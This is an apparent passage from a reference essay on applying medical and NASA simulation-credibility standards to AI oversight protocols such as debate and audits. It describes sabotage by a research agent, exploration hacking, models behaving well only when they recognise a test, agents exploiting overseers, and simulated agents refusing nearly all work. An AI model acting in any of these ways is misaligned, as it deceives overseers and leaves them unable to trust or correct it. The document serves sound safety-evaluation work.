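The risk determines how credible the model has to be. V&V 40 lists credibility factors, each with several levels of rigour. For example, the levels for the number of test samples are one, several, and enough for statistical analysis. The factors cover verification, validation, and applicability, which is how relevant the validation is to the context of use.

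The question about an oversight protocol should be specific, such as whether a company's reviewers will approve fewer faulty programs if a critic comments on each program first. "Does debate work?" is too broad. The context of use might be to pick two protocols out of six for a month's trial with those reviewers.

The FDA built on V&V 40 in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). V&V 40 assumes that engineers will validate a model with new, well-controlled laboratory tests, but the FDA accepts eight kinds of evidence, including comparisons with data from patients or whole populations. It also asks manufacturers to argue in writing that their evidence is adequate, once before they collect it and again afterward. Between the two arguments, it recommends that they send it the plan for comment. The guidance sets no fixed level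 of credibility for any type of device, so manufacturers and the agency have to settle the level case by case.

A model also needs to be more accurate when its prediction is close to the limit used to make the decision. FDA's *A "Threshold-based" Approach to Determining an Acceptance Criterion for Model Validation* (2025) includes this in the test a model has to pass. Suppose a company will accept an audit plan only if fewer than 5% of unsafe tasks get through. If the simulation predicts 1%, an error of three percentage points wouldn't change the decision, but if it predicts 4%, the same error might.

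### NASA's version

NASA developed its *Standard for Models and Simulations* partly in response to the investigation of the Columbia space shuttle accident. The current version, NASA-STD-7009B (2024), also combines influence and consequence, with five levels of each. The table shows when a project should follow the whole standard ("full"), when its managers and NASA's technical authority decide ("decide"), and when there is no pressing need to follow it ("no").

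| Influence of the simulation | Negligible consequence | Minor | Moderate | Significant | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling | no | decide | full | full | full |
| Significant | no | decide | decide | full | full |
| Moderate | no | decide | decide | decide | full |
| Minor | no | no | no | decide | decide |
| Negligible | no | no | no | no | decide |

A simulation has controlling influence on a decision when there are no data from the real system or a similar one, and no other model. A simulation of how next year's AI systems will respond to audits could easily be in this position. Its influence falls to "significant" if there are ample data from similar systems, so testing today's models makes the decision depend less on the simulation.

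NASA grades eleven factors from 0 to 4. Five concern the model's development: data quality, verification, validation, technical review and project management. Six concern a particular use of the model: how well the use matches what the developers validated, input quality, uncertainty, robustness, technical review and project management. The 2024 version of its standard separates the two groups because the people who use a model often didn't build it. A company that reuses a published audit simulation can rely on the original verification but still has to assess its own use.

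NASA warns against combining the grades. A model that scored 4 on every development factor except validation, where it scored 0, would have a high average of 3.2, even though nobody would know whether it resembled the real world.

The validation grades apply fairly easily to oversight. A scripted debate reaches level 1 if its design suits the question. It reaches level 2 if its results also match those from similar models and judges, and level 3 if they match those from the actual models and judges on representative tasks. Level 4 requires the results to match during real use, across the full range of work.

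### One bone plate, two decisions

*Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates* (Park and Lee, 2026) applies V&V 40 to metal plates that surgeons use to repair broken ribs. The paper uses one simulation for two decisions. The consequence of an error is medium in both, because a failed plate could injure the patient or require another operation.

The first decision is whether a plate with more screw holes performs as well as the existing design. The simulation is the only evidence, so its influence is high. The second decision is about plates that the manufacturer bends in advance. Engineers also test these plates physically, so the simulation's influence is medium.

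Park and Lee set goals for 23 credibility factors. They used the stricter goals for both decisions, so the main difference was how much error they would accept. For the bent plates, the error limit was 10%.

The simulation agreed with physical bending tests to within 5%. It predicted that extra holes would change the plate's performance by less than 0.2%, much less than the simulation's error. The prediction is still plausible if the simulation is wrong by about the same amount for both designs, because the errors then cancel in the comparison. But nobody tested a plate with the extra holes, and Park and Lee say such a test would add to the evidence. Similarly, a debate simulation can be off by five points on everyone's accuracy and still give the correct gain from debate, provided the error is the same with and without debate.

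The case also shows how much the framework leaves to judgement. Although the simulation was the only evidence for the first decision, Park and Lee accepted validation under a single loading condition, with too few samples for statistics. V&V 40 made them state these choices openly, but another team could have chosen differently. (ASME (2026) has since published its own worked example, for part of a knee implant.)

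### What does not carry over from physics

V&V 40 was designed for physics-based models. Viceconti and colleagues point out that it assumes a model's error stays small over a wide range of conditions and then grows smoothly. This is roughly true of a model that treats metal as perfectly elastic, which works well until the load nears the point where the metal bends permanently. They write that the standard "can be readily applied" to agent-based models, but in their conclusion they recommend caution with them.

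Reversing the order of two options drastically changed how often one model cooperated, and the teams in the audit game ended up silent or reporting depending on where they started. A test under nearly the same conditions as the intended use is therefore weaker evidence for simulated agents and language models than for a bone plate. For models that are only partly based on known mechanisms, Viceconti and colleagues recommend testing many points and never trusting predictions outside the tested range, and that advice suits oversight better.

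Simulated patients are more like simulated agents than bone plates are. *A risk and credibility framework for in silico clinical trials* adapts the approach to trials run on simulated patients. Its assessment covers how well the simulation agrees with clinical data and how relevant those data are to the planned trial.

The FDA's 2023 guidance excludes models that rely purely on machine learning. That exclusion applies to the AI systems a scripted simulation represents, though not to the simulation itself. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, a draft about drugs, keeps the concept of adequacy for a context of use and adds a section on maintaining a model's credibility over its lifetime.

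### A scale for oversight results

The table below is this reference's own untested proposal for applying these ideas to oversight protocols, not an established standard. Each use also needs everything required for the uses above it.

| Use of the result | Checks on the simulation | Evidence from real models | What would disqualify the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting a hypothesis | Full description; test against a case with a known answer | None | A bug produces it |
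| Choosing which protocols to test | Sensitivity analysis; swaps of behavioural rules | Small trial showing that the models can behave as the result assumes | The target system lacks something the mechanism needs |
| Ranking protocols | Independent re-implementation; same order across plausible budgets and error correlations | Linking experiment with several model families, held-back conditions and a simple baseline | A plausible change puts another protocol first, or the simulation does no better than the baseline |
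| Supplying a training signal | Simulated agents that learn to exploit the overseer | Training runs with real models, with regular tests on tasks that have known answers | Reward rises while accuracy falls, or agents stop doing legitimate work |
| Supporting a safety case | Written list of all premises; outside review | Evidence for each premise from the actual system and setting, with new tests after every change | An essential premise depends on the simulation alone |

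The order follows how much harm a mistake could do. A wrong hypothesis wastes a few days, and a poor choice of protocols to test wastes a trial. A wrong ranking puts the worse protocol into use. A bad training signal changes the model, so the damage can continue after the company has replaced the protocol. A mistaken safety case could lead the company to release a system that causes a catastrophe.

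SILICA grades claims into three tiers by the tests they have passed, whereas this table starts from a claim's intended use. As in any linking experiment, the number of tasks or models needed depends on how large a difference would change the decision.

The table's requirements apply when a decision depends mainly on the simulation result. They can be lower when it depends mainly on other evidence. For example, suppose a company uses a simulation to narrow six protocols to three, then compares those three with real judges. It needs less evidence that the simulated results transfer than a company that adopts the simulated winner. But the comparison can't show whether a dropped protocol was good, so the first company might also test one of the dropped three, chosen at random.

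### The debate safety case

A safety case gives the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The main danger they consider is sabotage, such as faked experimental results. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours at a time in a datacentre with no outside connection, then sends back a paper. The company then resets the datacentre.

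The company trains the agent through debate and continues the training while the agent is in use. Its argument has four main claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither debater could do much better with any other strategy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays below a set limit during use.
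4. The system can't cause an unacceptable outcome at that error rate.

A simulation can't supply several of the premises behind these claims.

The equilibrium claim requires evidence that the models tried the strategies that earn high reward. A model might avoid a good counterargument so that training doesn't reinforce it, which Buhl and colleagues call exploration hacking. A simulated learner's algorithm determines how it explores, so simulations can't show whether a language model would do this. Buhl and colleagues suggest several tests, such as training one debater further while keeping its opponent fixed, but say that nobody yet knows how to get a reliable guarantee.

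Training may not have found the right equilibrium, even if a proof shows that an equilibrium exists and a levelling reward suggests that training has settled. The silent teams in the audit game show that learners can get stuck, but they can't show where a large language model will end up.

Random mistakes by human judges should even out over training, but systematic ones won't. Buhl and colleagues propose measuring the systematic ones through trial debates on questions with known answers, though they note that the results may not carry over to questions nobody can check. Their plan also involves training against a model that imitates the human judges, so the company needs evidence that the imitation is accurate. A scripted judge wouldn't provide that evidence, because it would only reflect the researcher's assumptions about people.

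**Stability.** Small changes in the probabilities that the debaters assign to individual claims must not change the final answer. Buhl and colleagues left the space for this evidence blank. The protocol they have in mind doesn't answer unstable questions, so instability would make the system less useful but not less safe.

The argument works only if the stakes are low, meaning that a few mistakes can't cause a disaster. Whether that's true depends on the actual datacentre, its security and what the company does with the papers.

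A simulation can help with the arithmetic behind the fourth claim. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, 1% of its actions are harmful on average, and sabotage takes 20 harmful actions in one run. If harmful actions occur independently, about 0.3% of runs will contain 20 or more. But an agent that takes 20 harmful actions in half of its runs and none in the others has the same average, and could sabotage half of its runs. The calculation shows that the independence assumption matters, but testing that assumption requires evidence about the real agent.

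Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". In August 2026, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reported that training through debate made a model slightly more accurate at maths. That experiment didn't show that the model had tried every rewarding strategy, or that people would judge well on questions whose answers nobody can check.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises safety cases for AI alignment more generally, because many of them try to justify a system after its developers have built it. Safety-critical industries instead use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The criticism applies only partly to the debate sketch, which includes training during deployment, but it is a good reason to update the evidence after every change and to start collecting it before the company has a finished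 system it wants to release.

### One result, five uses

The claim "Certified audits reduce unsafe completions by 42 points" comes from Casheekar and Tangirala's comparison of two audit plans with the same budget, tested on small networks that had already learned to stay silent. The finding is therefore narrower than it sounds. "Certified" means that the plan passed their step-by-step test.

The result easily qualifies as a **hypothesis** that, when agents have learned to stay silent, concentrating audits on a few of them may work better than spreading the audits out.

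The simulated result may be good enough for **choosing which protocols to test** if the company's audits feed into its agents' training. In that case, the company should first check whether its agents ever report misconduct, then include the certified plan in its trial. If the agents never learn from audits, the company's system lacks the mechanism behind the result, so the company would need a different reason to test concentrated audits.

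The result isn't enough evidence for **ranking protocols**, because the gap between the two plans nearly vanished with a larger budget and nobody has compared them using language models. A suitable linking experiment would train language-model agents under both plans, at two or more budgets, and count legitimate tasks as well as unsafe ones.

Legitimate tasks matter even more if the audits supply a training signal, because some of the simulated teams learned to stop almost all work, whether or not it was safe.

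A **safety case** depends on how many unsafe tasks remain, which a 42-point reduction doesn't show. In the simulation, the certified plan still let through 57% of unsafe tasks. Even if real agents behaved exactly the same way, that would be a reason not to rely on these audits at that budget.

### If the models that matter do not exist yet

One objection to the table is that it requires evidence nobody can get, because the most dangerous models don't exist yet and results from tests on today's models may not apply to them.

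Medical engineers often can't test the real situation either. A metal implant can heat up during an MRI scan, but the FDA (2024) says in a webinar on its guidance that heating models are very difficult to validate with clinical data. Engineers use laboratory tests instead, and must then argue that these are relevant to patients. *Applicability Analysis of Validation Evidence for Biomedical Computational Models* describes how to break that argument into narrower questions.

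An overseer can do the same by asking whether the next model will receive messages through the same program, whether the same people will judge its work, and whether the conclusion depends on how persuasive the model is. The overseer can answer some of these before the model exists. For persuasiveness, the overseer can rely on a trend that has already predicted a newer model's results, as long as the next step is about as large as the one the trend predicted.

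This reply works reasonably well for the next version of a familiar model and for uses up to ranking protocols, but less well for a large jump in ability. It may fail completely if a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, which a bone plate can't do.

Buhl and colleagues respond to that danger by restricting the deployment so that a few errors can't cause a disaster, and by continuing to train the model on its real work. They admit that this doesn't cover high-stakes uses, where a single error may be unacceptable and later training would come too late. The objection is right that no available test is representative of those uses, but that doesn't make a simulation adequate. Under NASA's scheme, a simulation has more influence when real data are lacking, so it has to meet a higher standard. If nobody can meet that standard, the company doesn't yet have a safety case.

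### If strict requirements would stop useful theory

Another objection is that these requirements would discourage the theoretical work that new protocols come from. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, when language models were too weak to debate, so a rule requiring results from real models would have blocked the idea.

The table would have allowed it, since a hypothesis needs no evidence from real models. The table also leaves room for theory in more serious uses. Buhl and colleagues' argument requires one proof that capable enough players exist and another that the protocol gives nearly the same answers as a complete debate would. Proofs like these are useful because tests can't cover every possible strategy.

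Stricter requirements also do not have to mean more complicated simulations. Viceconti and colleagues point out that a more complex model usually has more uncertain inputs and can make basic mistakes harder to find. A scripted debate can stay simple while someone else measures how real judges behave.

The objection is stronger on cost. Few academic groups can afford to train large models, so most couldn't take their protocols past the ranking stage. AI companies would then decide which protocols get the most demanding tests. Public funding or access to company models would help.

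Waiting for evidence can also do harm if the company keeps using a protocol that is no better supported, so the same requirements should apply to the protocol already in use. The amount of evidence needed also depends on whether the new protocol would add to an existing check or replace it. Adding a critic to human review mostly risks wasted effort, as long as the reviewers don't become less careful. Replacing the reviewers with the critic could remove the only check that works, so it requires much stronger evidence.
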